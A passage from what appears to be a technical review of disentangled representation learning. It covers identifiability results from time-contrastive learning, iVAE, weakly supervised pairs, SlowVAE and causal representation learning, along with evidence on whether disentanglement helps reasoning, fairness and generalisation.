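Circular factors cause a different failure. Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on images that varied in hue and size. The latent most closely related to hue covered only part of the colour circle, and which part depended on the starting image. The best single latent had a normalized mutual information of 0.67 with hue. Their method, FactoMap, reached 0.89 on hue but did worse than β-VAE on size, at 0.78 against 0.87. FactoMap arranges typical images on a grid that wraps around in one direction, and in the cone-shaped version the circle of hues grows with the object's size. However, the researcher has to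 supply the shape of the grid, and so must know beforehand that one factor is circular. The study also covers only two factors at a time.

Cunningham's pointwise method, Riemannian ICA, has the same weakness as a VAE with equal precisions, because its axes are arbitrary when its eigenvalues are equal. It reached an MCC of 1.00 in tests with about 32 known sources, but accuracy fell when the eigenvalues were nearly equal, or when the samples lay too far from the chosen point for the local coordinates to remain valid. These tests used exact formulas for the geometry and the probability density. The density may not be available for a typical pretrained encoder, and the method needs third derivatives of the network, which Cunningham considers too computationally demanding.

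## Learning from pairs, time and interventions instead of labels

A map that mixes the factors can leave one distribution unchanged, but it is much harder for the same map to leave several unchanged. Suppose the images in the earlier sprite example come in pairs that differ in exactly one factor. Between the two images, the sprite moves horizontally or vertically if the factors are the positions, and along a slant if they are the mixed coordinates. A few pairs are enough to tell which set of factors is correct, without any position labels.

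### Sources that change over time

The first general result of this kind used time. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, considered independent sources whose distributions drift, such as signals that are sometimes strong and sometimes weak. An unknown smooth, invertible function mixes them. Time-contrastive learning recovers them as follows:

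1. Cut the recording into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label every data point with the number of its segment.
3. Train a neural network to guess the segment from the data point. Its last hidden layer gives a feature vector h(x), and a linear classifier on top turns the features into a guess.
4. Discard the classifier and apply linear ICA to the features.

The method works because the mixing function stays the same while the sources change. Let source i in segment τ have a log density λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ), up to a constant. For a Gaussian source with changing variance, q(s) is −s²/2 and λ is one over the variance. The log density of an observation also contains a term for how much the mixing stretches space, but this term is the same in every segment and cancels when we compare two of them:

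log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + constant

An ideal classifier has to compute exactly these differences using only weighted sums of its features. The features must therefore equal the values q(sᵢ) up to a linear transformation, which linear ICA then removes. This leaves something like the square of each source. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the data also determine the sources' signs, but warn that the method in their proof may be very difficult to implement.

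With n sources, the theorem needs at least n + 1 segments, because each segment after the first supplies one equation for the n unknown functions. The sources also have to change in sufficiently different ways. Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in one segment and variance 4 in the next. Their joint distribution is round in both segments, so rotating the sources leaves it unchanged. Adding more segments doesn't help if the two variances always change together. If only the first source's variance rises to 4, a 45-degree rotation produces outputs with a correlation of 0.6 in that segment, so the rotation can be detected.

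The method cannot recover sources that never change. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect classifier. In simulations with 20 sources, the classifier performed better than chance, but training became harder as the mixing network gained layers.

### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, brought this idea to VAEs. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, receives an additional observed variable u with every input. This can be the time, the previous frame or a class label, and the label may be noisy. The fixed prior becomes a conditional one,

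p(z|u) = p(z₁|u) p(z₂|u) … p(z_n|u)

in which a network or look-up table turns u into the parameters of each latent's distribution. The encoder also receives u, and the objective is otherwise the familiar one:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x, u) ‖ p(z|u))

The latents have to be independent only among inputs with the same u, so they may be correlated in the data as a whole. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a model is unidentifiable if its prior is not conditioned on a variable like u, whatever the prior's shape.

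The same counting as before gives the number of values that u must take. If u affects k parameters of each of the n latents' distributions, there are nk unknown functions, so the argument requires nk + 1 values of u. Ten latents whose means and variances both vary would require 21 values, but a label that only distinguishes day from night has two.

How well the model can then recover the latents depends on how u affects them. If u changes their variances, the model can typically recover each latent up to a function of that latent alone, in an unknown order. If u only shifts the means of Gaussian latents, the model can recover them only up to an arbitrary linear mixture. For example, suppose three classes have latent means (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with variance 1 throughout. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees moves the last two means to (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41), but the latents are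 still independent with variance 1 within every class, so the class labels can't rule out the rotation.

The guarantee assumes that u accounts for all the dependence between factors. Suppose u is the type of vehicle. If black is more common among large cars than small ones, colour and size remain dependent among cars, and the guarantee no longer applies. It also fails for any factor whose distribution is the same for every value of u.

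### Consistency and restrictiveness

Often a researcher knows something about one factor and nothing about the others. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what such partial knowledge buys. They split disentanglement into two properties, here for a latent that should represent size:

- *Consistency*: as long as the latent stays fixed, the size of the generated object never changes, whatever the other latents do.
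- *Restrictiveness*: changing only this latent changes nothing except size.

A latent can be consistent with a factor without being restricted to it, and vice versa. For example, a generator might draw a dot at horizontal position z₁ and vertical position z₁ + z₂. Then z₁ is consistent with horizontal position, because nothing else affects that position, but z₁ isn't restricted to it, because changing z₁ also moves the dot vertically. The second latent, z₂, is restricted to vertical position but not consistent with it, because z₁ also affects vertical position.

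Shu and colleagues prove which property each kind of supervision guarantees, provided that the trained generator reproduces the supervised data exactly:

| Supervision for one factor | Guarantee for its latent |
|---|---|
| Labels giving the factor's value | Consistency |
| Pairs of images that share the factor | Consistency |
| Pairs with a note of which image has the larger value | Consistency |
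| Pairs in which only this factor changes | Restrictiveness |

Even full labels for a factor don't guarantee that the model disentangles it. For example, labels for handwritten digits ensure that a fixed digit latent always produces the same digit, but changing that latent may also change the slant.

These guarantees can be combined. If every latent is consistent, each factor depends only on its own latent, so every latent is also restricted and the whole code is disentangled. One kind of pair for each factor is therefore enough. Pairs that change overlapping sets of factors also help. If only colour and size change in some pairs, and only size and shape change in others, the size latent must be restricted to size, even though size never changes alone.

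In experiments with GANs on five data sets, supervising every factor gave consistently high disentanglement scores. Among 864 models trained on Shapes3D, each with supervision for only one of the two properties, those that scored high on one also tended to score high on the other, which the theory doesn't predict. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the models' inductive bias and suspect that it misled earlier researchers into thinking that labels or shared-factor pairs were sufficient.

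The rules for overlaps require that the factors can vary separately. They can fail if, for example, every object is either a red cube or a blue ball, because changing color or shape alone cannot turn one into the other. The theory also assumes that the image reveals every factor, so it doesn't cover images in which one object hides another. Measuring the two properties requires only suitable pairs, so a model can be tuned without knowing the factors' values.

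### Pairs with unknown changes

All of these pairs come with a record of which factor they share. Other pairs do not, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, where some joints have moved and the light may have changed but nobody has recorded which factors differ. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) showed in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can still be enough for disentanglement.

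In their model, the second image has the same factor values as the first except for k factors, whose values are sampled again. Their theorem assumes that k is known and fixed, that the factors are continuous and independent, and that the decoder is smooth and invertible. The set of factors that change must also vary from pair to pair. If colour and size always changed together, a model could learn from the pairs to separate them from the other factors but not from each other.

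The exact condition is that, for every factor, it must be possible for two randomly chosen pairs to have only that factor in common among those they keep. Taken literally, this excludes the easy case of five factors with one change per pair, because each pair keeps four factors and any two pairs therefore have at least three kept factors in common. But an earlier step of the same proof separates the changed factors from the kept ones, which isolates the changed factor when there is only one. The condition therefore seems stricter than necessary.

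The algorithm doesn't need to know k. It modifies a β-VAE so that the two images of a pair must agree on some latents:

1. Encode both images, which gives two Gaussians for each latent.
2. For each latent, compute the KL divergence δ between its two Gaussians.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest δ.
4. Treat every latent below the threshold as shared, and replace its two Gaussians with an average. Leave the others alone.
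5. Sample from the results, decode both images, and train on the usual β-VAE objective for the pair.

Suppose the five latents have divergences of 0.02, 0.05, 3.1, 0.01 and 0.04. The threshold is (3.1 + 0.01)/2 = 1.555, so only the third latent counts as changed. If the encoder's standard deviation is 0.1 throughout, the third latent's two means are about 0.25 apart, and the decoder receives both. The first latent's means are only 0.02 apart, say 0.50 and 0.52, and the decoder receives 0.51 for both images.

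The averaging worsens reconstructions when the code mixes factors. Suppose a purely horizontal move shifts two latents, with divergences of 3.1 and 1.2. The program averages the second latent across the two images, so the decoder gets a position that belongs to neither. The reconstructions improve if the encoder puts the whole move into one latent.

The threshold can find the wrong number of changes even when the encoder is disentangled, although Locatello and colleagues write that it always finds the right one. If an object moves a long way and also grows a little, a perfect encoder could produce the same 3.1 and 1.2, and the program would wrongly treat size as shared. When every factor changes, it always treats at least one as shared. The rule works best when few factors change. In the experiments, scores were highest with one changed factor per pair and approached those of an ordinary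 β-VAE as the number grew.

The main comparison used pairs with a random number of changes. The table gives median scores for Ada-GVAE, the version that takes plain averages of means and variances, and for whichever of the six unsupervised methods did best:

| Data set | DCI disentanglement: best unsupervised | Ada-GVAE | MIG: best unsupervised | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
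| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The gains are large on dSprites and Shapes3D but very small on SmallNORB, where the best unsupervised method had a higher FactorVAE score, at 0.68 against 0.56. On Cars3D, DCI disentanglement nearly doubled while MIG barely changed, perhaps because some factors are still encoded in several latents, which MIG penalises but DCI disentanglement does not.

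The comparison slightly favours learning from pairs, because Locatello and colleagues selected among the Ada-GVAE models but not among the unsupervised ones. They selected without labels, choosing the models with the lowest reconstruction error on the pairs. The 2019 study had found no label-free quantity that reliably tracked disentanglement, but reconstruction error did so here, probably because averaging worsens reconstruction when the code mixes factors. Ada-GVAE remained competitive even when the unsupervised models were selected using the true factors.

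Giving the program an annotation of which factors had changed helped when the annotation was complete. When several factors had changed but the annotation listed only one, an older method that relied on it did considerably worse, so a partly correct annotation can be worse than none.

All these pairs came from data sets with known factors, and each shared factor had exactly the same value in both images. Such pairs are harder to get from the real world, where everything tends to change a little. However, researchers studying a language model's activations can construct pairs of texts for a similar purpose.

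### Sparse change in natural video

A looser assumption for video is that every factor may change between frames, but usually by very little. Klindt and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, tracked the positions and sizes of objects in natural videos and found that most changes between frames were small, with occasional large jumps. Their SlowVAE therefore models the change in each latent with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

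The shape of this distribution fixes the axes. Under a Laplace distribution, the penalty for a step is proportional to the sum of the absolute changes in the latents. A horizontal step of length 1 has a penalty of 1 if one latent encodes horizontal position. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both latents change by 0.71 and the penalty is 1.41. A Gaussian would penalise the squared changes, which add up to 1 at either angle, so it couldn't be used to choose between the two codes.

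Klindt and colleagues prove that sparse transitions of this kind make the latents identifiable up to order and sign, provided the factors change independently. But a panning camera shifts every object together, and a car driving towards the camera gets larger and moves down the picture at the same time. A sparse code may then use one latent for "approaching" instead of separate latents for size and height, which is a sensible description of the scene but not the intended one.

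A proof also doesn't ensure that a trained network reaches the solution, as SlowVAE's low score on Zietlow and colleagues' altered Shapes3D images showed.

### Interventions

Most of these methods treat the factors as independent, either outright or given u. *Causal representation learning* lets one factor influence another and uses information from interventions. It assumes that an intervention on one factor changes the mechanism that generates that factor and leaves the mechanisms for the others unchanged.

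The earlier example of height h and foot length l shows why this helps. The mixtures h′ = 1.65h − 1.18l and l′ = 1.18h − 0.24l have the same joint distribution as h and l, so observation alone can't rule them out. Now suppose an intervention assigns foot length at random, with the same variance as before. Height keeps its distribution, and the only change is that foot length no longer depends on it. For the mixtures, the variances rise from 1 to about 4.1 and 1.5, and the best linear prediction of each from the other also changes. No intervention on h′ alone or l′ alone could cause all of these changes, so a researcher who knows that the intervention had a single target can reject the mixtures.

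The theorems differ in what they assume about the interventions and the causal relations. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) assumes the interventions are known. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) assumes linear relations between the causal variables but allows the map from those variables to the observations to be nonlinear. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) assumes neither linear relations nor known intervention targets, but for more than two variables it requires a pair of different interventions on each variable, both of which must cut the variable off from its causes completely.

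Laboratory interventions are rarely that clean, since a drug can affect several processes in a cell at once. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) therefore assumes only that each genetic or chemical perturbation shifts a few latents, without specifying which. The identity of the perturbation plays the role of u in the iVAE.

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei et al., 2026) applies a similar sparsity assumption to the hidden parameters of a physical system, such as masses and spring constants. Suppose one parameter affects only the first of two measured quantities and another affects only the second. A code containing half their sum and half their difference predicts the motion just as well, but each quantity then depends on both latents, making four connections instead of two. A model that must predict accurately with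 as few connections as possible will avoid this code. This method can single out a parameter only if no other parameter influences everything it influences.

That condition often fails when every influence a parameter ever has is counted. In a box of colliding balls, for example, each ball's mass can eventually affect every other ball. Baumgartner and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider the connections active at each moment, when a mass affects only the balls in the current collision. In tests on four simulated systems, a model with one fixed set of connections reached an MCC close to 1 only on the two where the strict condition holds, while a model that chose its connections anew at each step did so on all four. The models without a sparsity penalty predicted the motion about equally well but mostly recovered mixed parameters, so predictive accuracy alone would not have revealed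 the difference. The theory requires knowing the number of parameters in advance, and sparsity gives no information if every parameter influences everything all the time.

Physical experiments often reveal some hidden factors without changing them, as when weighing an object reveals its mass. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) builds on this fact. Its model has one encoder that takes the observation and sets the latents' means, and another that takes the chosen action and sets their variances. The model can therefore add enough noise to hide any latent that the action's outcome doesn't depend on. If each action uses as few latents as possible, the theory guarantees that latents shared by several actions do not mix with the rest.

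Suppose one action measures the gravitational force on an object, which depends on its mass m, and another measures the force in an electric field, which depends on its charge q. If a researcher can perform each action alone and both together, the code must separate m from q. If the second action is only available in combination with the first, the code (m, m + q) works as well as (m, q), and only the mass is certain to have its own latent. Similarly, in a simulation with four abstract factors and two actions, the model almost completely separated the one factor that affected both outcomes, while some of the others stayed mixed.

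The actions also determine which quantities count as factors. In a simulated experiment, one action put an object through a collision, and the other placed it in an electric field and recorded its path. The model learned the object's mass m and the ratio q/m, rather than m and the charge q, because the path depends only on the ratio. The ratio is a valid physical quantity, but isolating the charge would require a different experiment. When Muñoz-Gil and colleagues added a magnetic field that the experimenter did not control, mass and charge affected the outcomes of both actions, and both latents became mixtures of the two.

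## Whether disentangled representations improve learning, reasoning, fairness and generalisation

Researchers since Schmidhuber have expected a code with one latent per factor to make later tasks easier. They usually test this by training a second model to do a *downstream* task using the codes of a fixed encoder, and checking whether encoders with higher disentanglement scores give better results. Among unsupervised VAEs, the more disentangled ones do better on some downstream tasks, but it is hard to show that disentanglement is the cause. The clearest gains come from codes that contain the true factors and from encoders trained with weak supervision.

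### Learning from few labels

In their 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues used the simplest downstream task, predicting the true factors from the code. They trained logistic regression classifiers and gradient boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). To measure how efficiently a classifier learns, they divided its average accuracy with 100 training examples by its average accuracy with 10,000. This ratio did not reliably rise with the disentanglement scores.

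Decision trees should have been a favourable test for disentanglement. Each branch compares one latent with a threshold, so if a single latent encodes horizontal position, one branch can separate left from right. If the latents lie at 45 degrees to the factors, the tree needs many small steps to approximate the same boundary. By contrast, logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights can learn just as easily from a rotated code, because rotating the latents and weights together changes neither the predictions nor the penalty.

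However, the ratio doesn't measure how accurate a code is. A constant code gives the same poor accuracy with 100 examples as with 10,000, so its efficiency is about 1. A code with accuracies of 30 and 60 per cent has the same efficiency as one with 45 and 90 per cent, although the second is more accurate with both 100 and 10,000 examples. Disentangled codes could therefore give higher accuracy at every sample size without raising the ratio.

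Accuracy rose with every score except Modularity on the dSprites variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D. On other data sets, such as Cars3D, the correlation was weaker or absent. Even where it was strong, the scores may partly measure how much information a code holds rather than how well it separates that information. For example, a code that leaves out rotation gets a lower FactorVAE score even if it separates the other factors perfectly, and no classifier can predict rotation from it. If many trained models lack a factor, scores and accuracy will be correlated across models even if separation does nothing to improve accuracy.

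In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) add that some disentanglement scores, by design, measure something close to what the downstream task requires. DCI disentanglement and SAP are both computed from predictors trained on the code, so a code may score well only because factors are easy to predict from it.

Locatello and colleagues also warned against drawing strong conclusions from their negative result. Few of their models were well disentangled, and models trained with labels might have produced a different result.

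### Abstract reasoning

Van Steenkiste and colleagues chose a harder task, based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a type of puzzle used in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the solver has to choose it from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant within each row. For example, if the objects are all red in the first row and all blue in the second, and the third row starts with two green objects, the missing object must be green. The other factors vary, so the solver also has to work out which factors stay constant.

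They built the puzzles from Shapes3D and a modified dSprites with coloured objects, grey backgrounds and no rotation. On each data set they trained six methods at six penalty strengths with five seeds, for a total of 360 encoders across both data sets. They then trained ten reasoning networks on each encoder's codes. Each network compares the codes of every pair of images in the grid, adds up the results and scores each candidate.

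During the first 20,000 training steps, the accuracy of the reasoning networks correlated strongly with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, slightly less with DCI disentanglement, and only weakly with MIG and SAP. The encoder's reconstruction error was a much worse predictor. This is some evidence against the information confound, because an encoder with a low reconstruction error must have kept most of the information in the image. By 100,000 steps, the disentanglement scores no longer correlated strongly with accuracy and reconstruction error had become the better predictor, so a network with enough training can evidently learn to use an entangled code if it contains the necessary information.

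Each training step used 32 new puzzles, so the "early" stage of 20,000 steps covers 640,000 puzzles. The result shows that disentangled codes reduce the training needed when puzzles are plentiful, but it is little evidence about learning from a few hundred.

The puzzles also suit disentangled codes unusually well. If a row has a constant colour and one latent encodes colour, that latent stays constant while the others vary. If the code mixes colour with size, there may be no latent that stays constant. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test for almost the same pattern, so it is not surprising that they predict success on these puzzles better than MIG does. A puzzle about a mixture of factors, such as a constant ratio of width to height, might favour a different code.

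An earlier paper, *Improving Generalization for Abstract Reasoning Tasks Using Disentangled Feature Representations* (2018), reported that networks did much better on Raven-style puzzles with the codes of a disentangled VAE than with supervised training alone, especially on unfamiliar puzzles. But only the networks using VAE codes had the benefit of pretraining. Van Steenkiste and colleagues found that a random selection of pretrained encoders beat networks trained from scratch, which sometimes got stuck giving all six candidate answers the same probability. Pretraining, rather than disentanglement, could therefore explain much of the earlier gain.

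### Fairness

The fairness question is whether predictions depend on something that should not matter. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, treated one factor as the target that a classifier has to predict, and another as the sensitive factor, which it should ignore. They used *demographic parity*, which requires the predictions to have the same distribution for every value of the sensitive factor. If ŷ is the prediction and s the sensitive factor, which has |S| possible values, then

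unfairness = (1/|S|) Σ_s TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ|s))

TV is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no prediction is the difference in the probability of "yes". If a classifier says "yes" to 70 per cent of red objects and 30 per cent of blue ones, and the colours are equally common, the overall rate is 50 per cent and the unfairness is 0.2.

In their experiments, the target and the sensitive factor were independent, so a classifier could be unfair only if it made errors. Suppose an image shows only whether an object looks bright, which it does if it is white or if a lamp is on. The object is white half the time, and the lamp is independently on half the time. A bright image then shows a white object with probability 2/3, and a dark image never does. A classifier that predicts "white" at random with exactly these probabilities does so for 2/3 of the images with the lamp on, but only 1/3 of those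 with the lamp off. Both rates differ from the overall rate of 1/2 by 1/6, so the classifier's unfairness is 1/6 even though its probabilities are correct.

Disentanglement can't help in this example, because the image doesn't contain the missing information. It could help if the code contained both factors but the classifier had trouble separating them. With separate latents for colour and lamp, the classifier could ignore the lamp latent.

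Locatello and colleagues tested this on the 12,600 models from the earlier study, using every pair of factors as target and sensitive factor. The classifiers were gradient boosted trees trained on 10,000 labelled examples. Unfairness reached 15 to 25 per cent on five of the seven data sets. Models with higher disentanglement scores had consistently lower unfairness, except when disentanglement was measured by Modularity. The correlation was strongest for DCI disentanglement.

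More accurate classifiers were also fairer, as expected if unfairness comes from errors, so the information confound arises here too. To adjust for it, Locatello and colleagues compared each model with the five models closest in accuracy. For example, if a model has a DCI score of 0.5 and an unfairness of 0.06, and its five neighbours average 0.4 and 0.08, its adjusted values are +0.1 and −0.02. Higher adjusted scores still tended to go with lower unfairness, but the correlations were weaker. They disappeared for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and for MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP on SmallNORB. The remaining correlations make it less likely that information alone explains the result, although Locatello and colleagues note that a different set of models could give different correlations.

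Because fairness correlates with accuracy, accuracy can help select a fairer model. When a classifier was trained on each model with the same seed, the most accurate one was fairer than a randomly chosen one in 84.2 per cent of trials. This selection needs labels for the target but not for the sensitive factor. It also needs many models to choose from. The sensitive factors in these experiments were properties such as an object's colour or position, which are simpler than the attributes of people.

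### Correlated training factors

The fairness experiments used independent factors, but in practice the sensitive factor is often correlated with the target. Träuble and colleagues, in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, trained the same six methods on images in which two factors tended to rise together. They drew the two factors c₁ and c₂ with probability proportional to

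exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α matches the two ranges and σ sets how far the pair may stray from the line. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They then measured how hard it was to separate the two factors in the code, using a score that is higher for more entangled pairs:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Other pairs at σ = 0.2 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
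| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Correlating the two factors made them more entangled on all three data sets, but the effect was large only on Shapes3D. The usual scores were not enough to reveal it because they average over all factors. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2, one latent followed the line along which size and angle rise together, and another followed departures from that line. A similar code for height and foot length would have one latent for overall size and another for foot size relative to height. The correlation also made the codes less fair, as measured by a score based on the mutual information between latents and factors.

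This entangled model could still reconstruct combinations of factors that had almost no chance of appearing in training, such as a large object at a small viewing angle. The codes for these combinations extended the grid that the training images formed in the latent space. This analysis covers only one model, but it shows that a code can extend to new combinations without separating the factors.

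If the two latents are a rotated version of the two factors, a few labels should be enough to undo the rotation, because a linear map from two latents to two factors has only six parameters, four weights and two offsets. With 100 labelled images out of the 480,000 in Shapes3D, linear regression lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score at σ = 0.2 fell only to 0.15. The correction can fail if the correlation is spread over more than two latents, or if a factor has no natural order, as with object colour, though a nonlinear map can help in those cases. The researcher also has to know which factors are correlated to label them.

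### New combinations and values outside the training range

A model that has learned separate factors should be able to recombine them, as someone who has seen red cubes and blue balls can imagine a blue cube. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero et al., 2021) tested whether VAEs could reconstruct images from dSprites and Shapes3D with factor combinations or values missing from training. A later paper, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott et al., 2021), reports that the test found only limited generalisation. Reconstruction mainly tests the decoder, so the failures don't show whether the encoder had placed the new images correctly in the latent space.

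Schott and colleagues therefore tested encoders, by predicting the factors of new images. They compared 17 approaches, training more than 2,000 models on dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and a set of generated celebrity faces. Four of the approaches were disentanglement methods: β-VAE, which is unsupervised, and Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL, which learn from pairs or sequences. For these, a small network learned to predict the factors from the fixed code. The other approaches were networks trained directly on the labels, some of them pretrained on large collections of photographs. About 30 per cent of the images were for training, chosen in one of four ways:

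- *Random*: any images, as a baseline.
- *Composition*: every value appears, but certain combinations do not. For instance, no object is both large and far to the right.
- *Interpolation*: some values in the middle of the range are missing.
- *Extrapolation*: all values above some limit are missing.

Performance fell sharply compared with the random split, most of all on the real photographs of MPI3D. The main exception was Shapes3D, where models largely succeeded at composition and interpolation. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the wall, floor and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot.

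When a factor was outside its training range, the models usually predicted a value inside the range. For example, if training sizes run from 0 to 3, a model shown an object of size 5 might predict 3. Predictions for the other factors stayed fairly accurate. A supervised network can therefore treat factors separately in its predictions without a representation designed to separate them.

The disentanglement methods did worse on the new images than the supervised networks. Among the disentanglement models, higher DCI scores correlated with better predictions (0.63), though the correlation varied by data set and split. Schott and colleagues computed the DCI score from the codes of training and test images together, which may inflate the correlation, because an encoder that encodes test images badly will score worse on both measures. They report that Dittadi and colleagues, in *On the Transfer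 of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2021), also found a slight correlation when a single factor went beyond its training range.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, argue that the problem lies in using a single number for each factor. They modified several methods so that each unit of the code is a vector, and trained them on a random tenth of the images. A linear classifier then had to recognise the factors in the remaining combinations, after training on 500 labels. The results on Shapes3D, averaged over 15 runs, were:

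| Method | DCI: numbers | DCI: vectors | Accuracy: numbers | Accuracy: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Structural autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| VCT (a transformer) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Replacing single numbers with vectors raised accuracy for every method but raised the DCI score only for FactorVAE. For β-TCVAE, accuracy doubled while the DCI score halved. The most likely explanation is that a wider code holds more information. Information is again a confound, but here it raises accuracy in a code with a lower disentanglement score. Copying each number several times did not help, so the gain must come from what the wider networks learn. Yang and colleagues found that, among runs of the same vector-based method, more disentangled codes gave better classification but no better regression.

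Their split is also much easier than those of Schott and colleagues. Each Shapes3D image has 51 others that differ from it in exactly one factor. If the training set is a random tenth of all images, the chance that it contains none of these 51 is 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.5 per cent. Almost every "new" combination therefore differs from some training image in just one factor.

The most informative part of the study uses codes that Yang and colleagues built by hand from the true factors:

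| Code | DCI | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Factors mixed by a random invertible matrix | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Factors with a different scale and offset in the test images | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Both changes | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

A linear model predicts the factors of new combinations almost perfectly from the mixed code, which contains the same information as the true factors but is badly entangled. It fails on the code with the shifted test images, although that code is perfectly disentangled by its DCI score. Performance on this task therefore depends on whether new images are encoded in the same way as the training images, and hardly at all on whether each factor has its own latent.

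More recent papers still treat the question as open. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) says the link between disentanglement and compositional generalisation is debated, with gains in some settings and no correlation in others. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls the link unclear, and cites a 2024 study by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models still failed when factors interacted. Rotation and shape interact, for example, because the way rotation changes the pixels depends on the shape. Learning to rotate squares therefore doesn't by itself teach a decoder to rotate hearts, even if its code has a separate latent for rotation.

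### True factors and weak supervision

Codes made from the true factors come closest to providing the benefits claimed for disentanglement. In van Steenkiste and colleagues' experiments, reasoning networks that received the true factors did well after only a few training steps. When Schott and colleagues replaced the encoder with an oracle that outputs the true factors, up to order and sign, the readout network generalised almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99 on the test images. But the oracle also correctly encodes images outside the training range, which is the hard part of the task. Yang and colleagues' results with hand-built codes suggest that an oracle that mixed the factors would do just as well with a linear readout.

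Weak supervision has improved fairness without labels for the sensitive factor. Locatello and colleagues found that Ada-GVAE, trained on pairs that differ in one unknown factor, gave fairer classifiers than unsupervised models. They could also choose among the trained models without observing the target or the sensitive factor. Träuble and colleagues used similar pairs on correlated data. The codes often reached a perfect DCI score even under strong correlation, and unfairness fell, sometimes to zero. The pairs followed the correlation too, so size changed only to values that were plausible for the viewing angle. In his dissertation, Locatello lists abstract reasoning and generalisation among the other tasks for which weakly supervised codes were useful.

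The generalisation claim is harder to reconcile with the results of Schott and colleagues. Three of the disentanglement methods they studied have identifiability proofs based on pairs or sequences. These proofs apply only to the training distribution, so they do not guarantee that the encoder handles an object larger than any in training.

For unsupervised models, the positive results on reasoning and fairness are correlations across hundreds or thousands of runs. They don't help someone with a single run, who cannot tell without labels how disentangled its representation is. Someone with many runs and labels for one task can reasonably choose the run with the highest accuracy on that task, without measuring disentanglement.

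## What networks trained on prediction tasks recover about latent factors

Most of the methods so far learn a representation first and use it for a task afterwards. Image classifiers and language models instead learn a representation in their hidden layers while training to predict a label or the next word. Although this training objective has no term for the factors of variation, several theorems show that such networks recover the factors up to an unknown linear map if the data meet certain assumptions. Separating the factors then requires undoing that map, which is the mixing problem of linear ICA.

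### Two networks with the same predictions

Consider a network that makes its prediction by comparing a representation f(x) of the input with a vector g(y) for each possible answer y. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The predicted probability of an answer is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks make the same predictions, their representations are linear transformations of each other. The proof compares two answers, a and b. The denominator cancels, which leaves

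log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

A second network with the same predictions has the same left-hand side, so the two networks' right-hand sides are equal for every input. If the representations have M dimensions, M pairs of answers give M linear equations that connect f(x) to the second network's f′(x). As long as the equations are independent in both networks, we can solve them to get f′(x) = A f(x), with the same matrix A for every input.

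This requires at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the dimension of the representation. The smallest GPT-2 model easily meets this requirement, with tens of thousands of tokens and a 768-dimensional representation, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 features does not.

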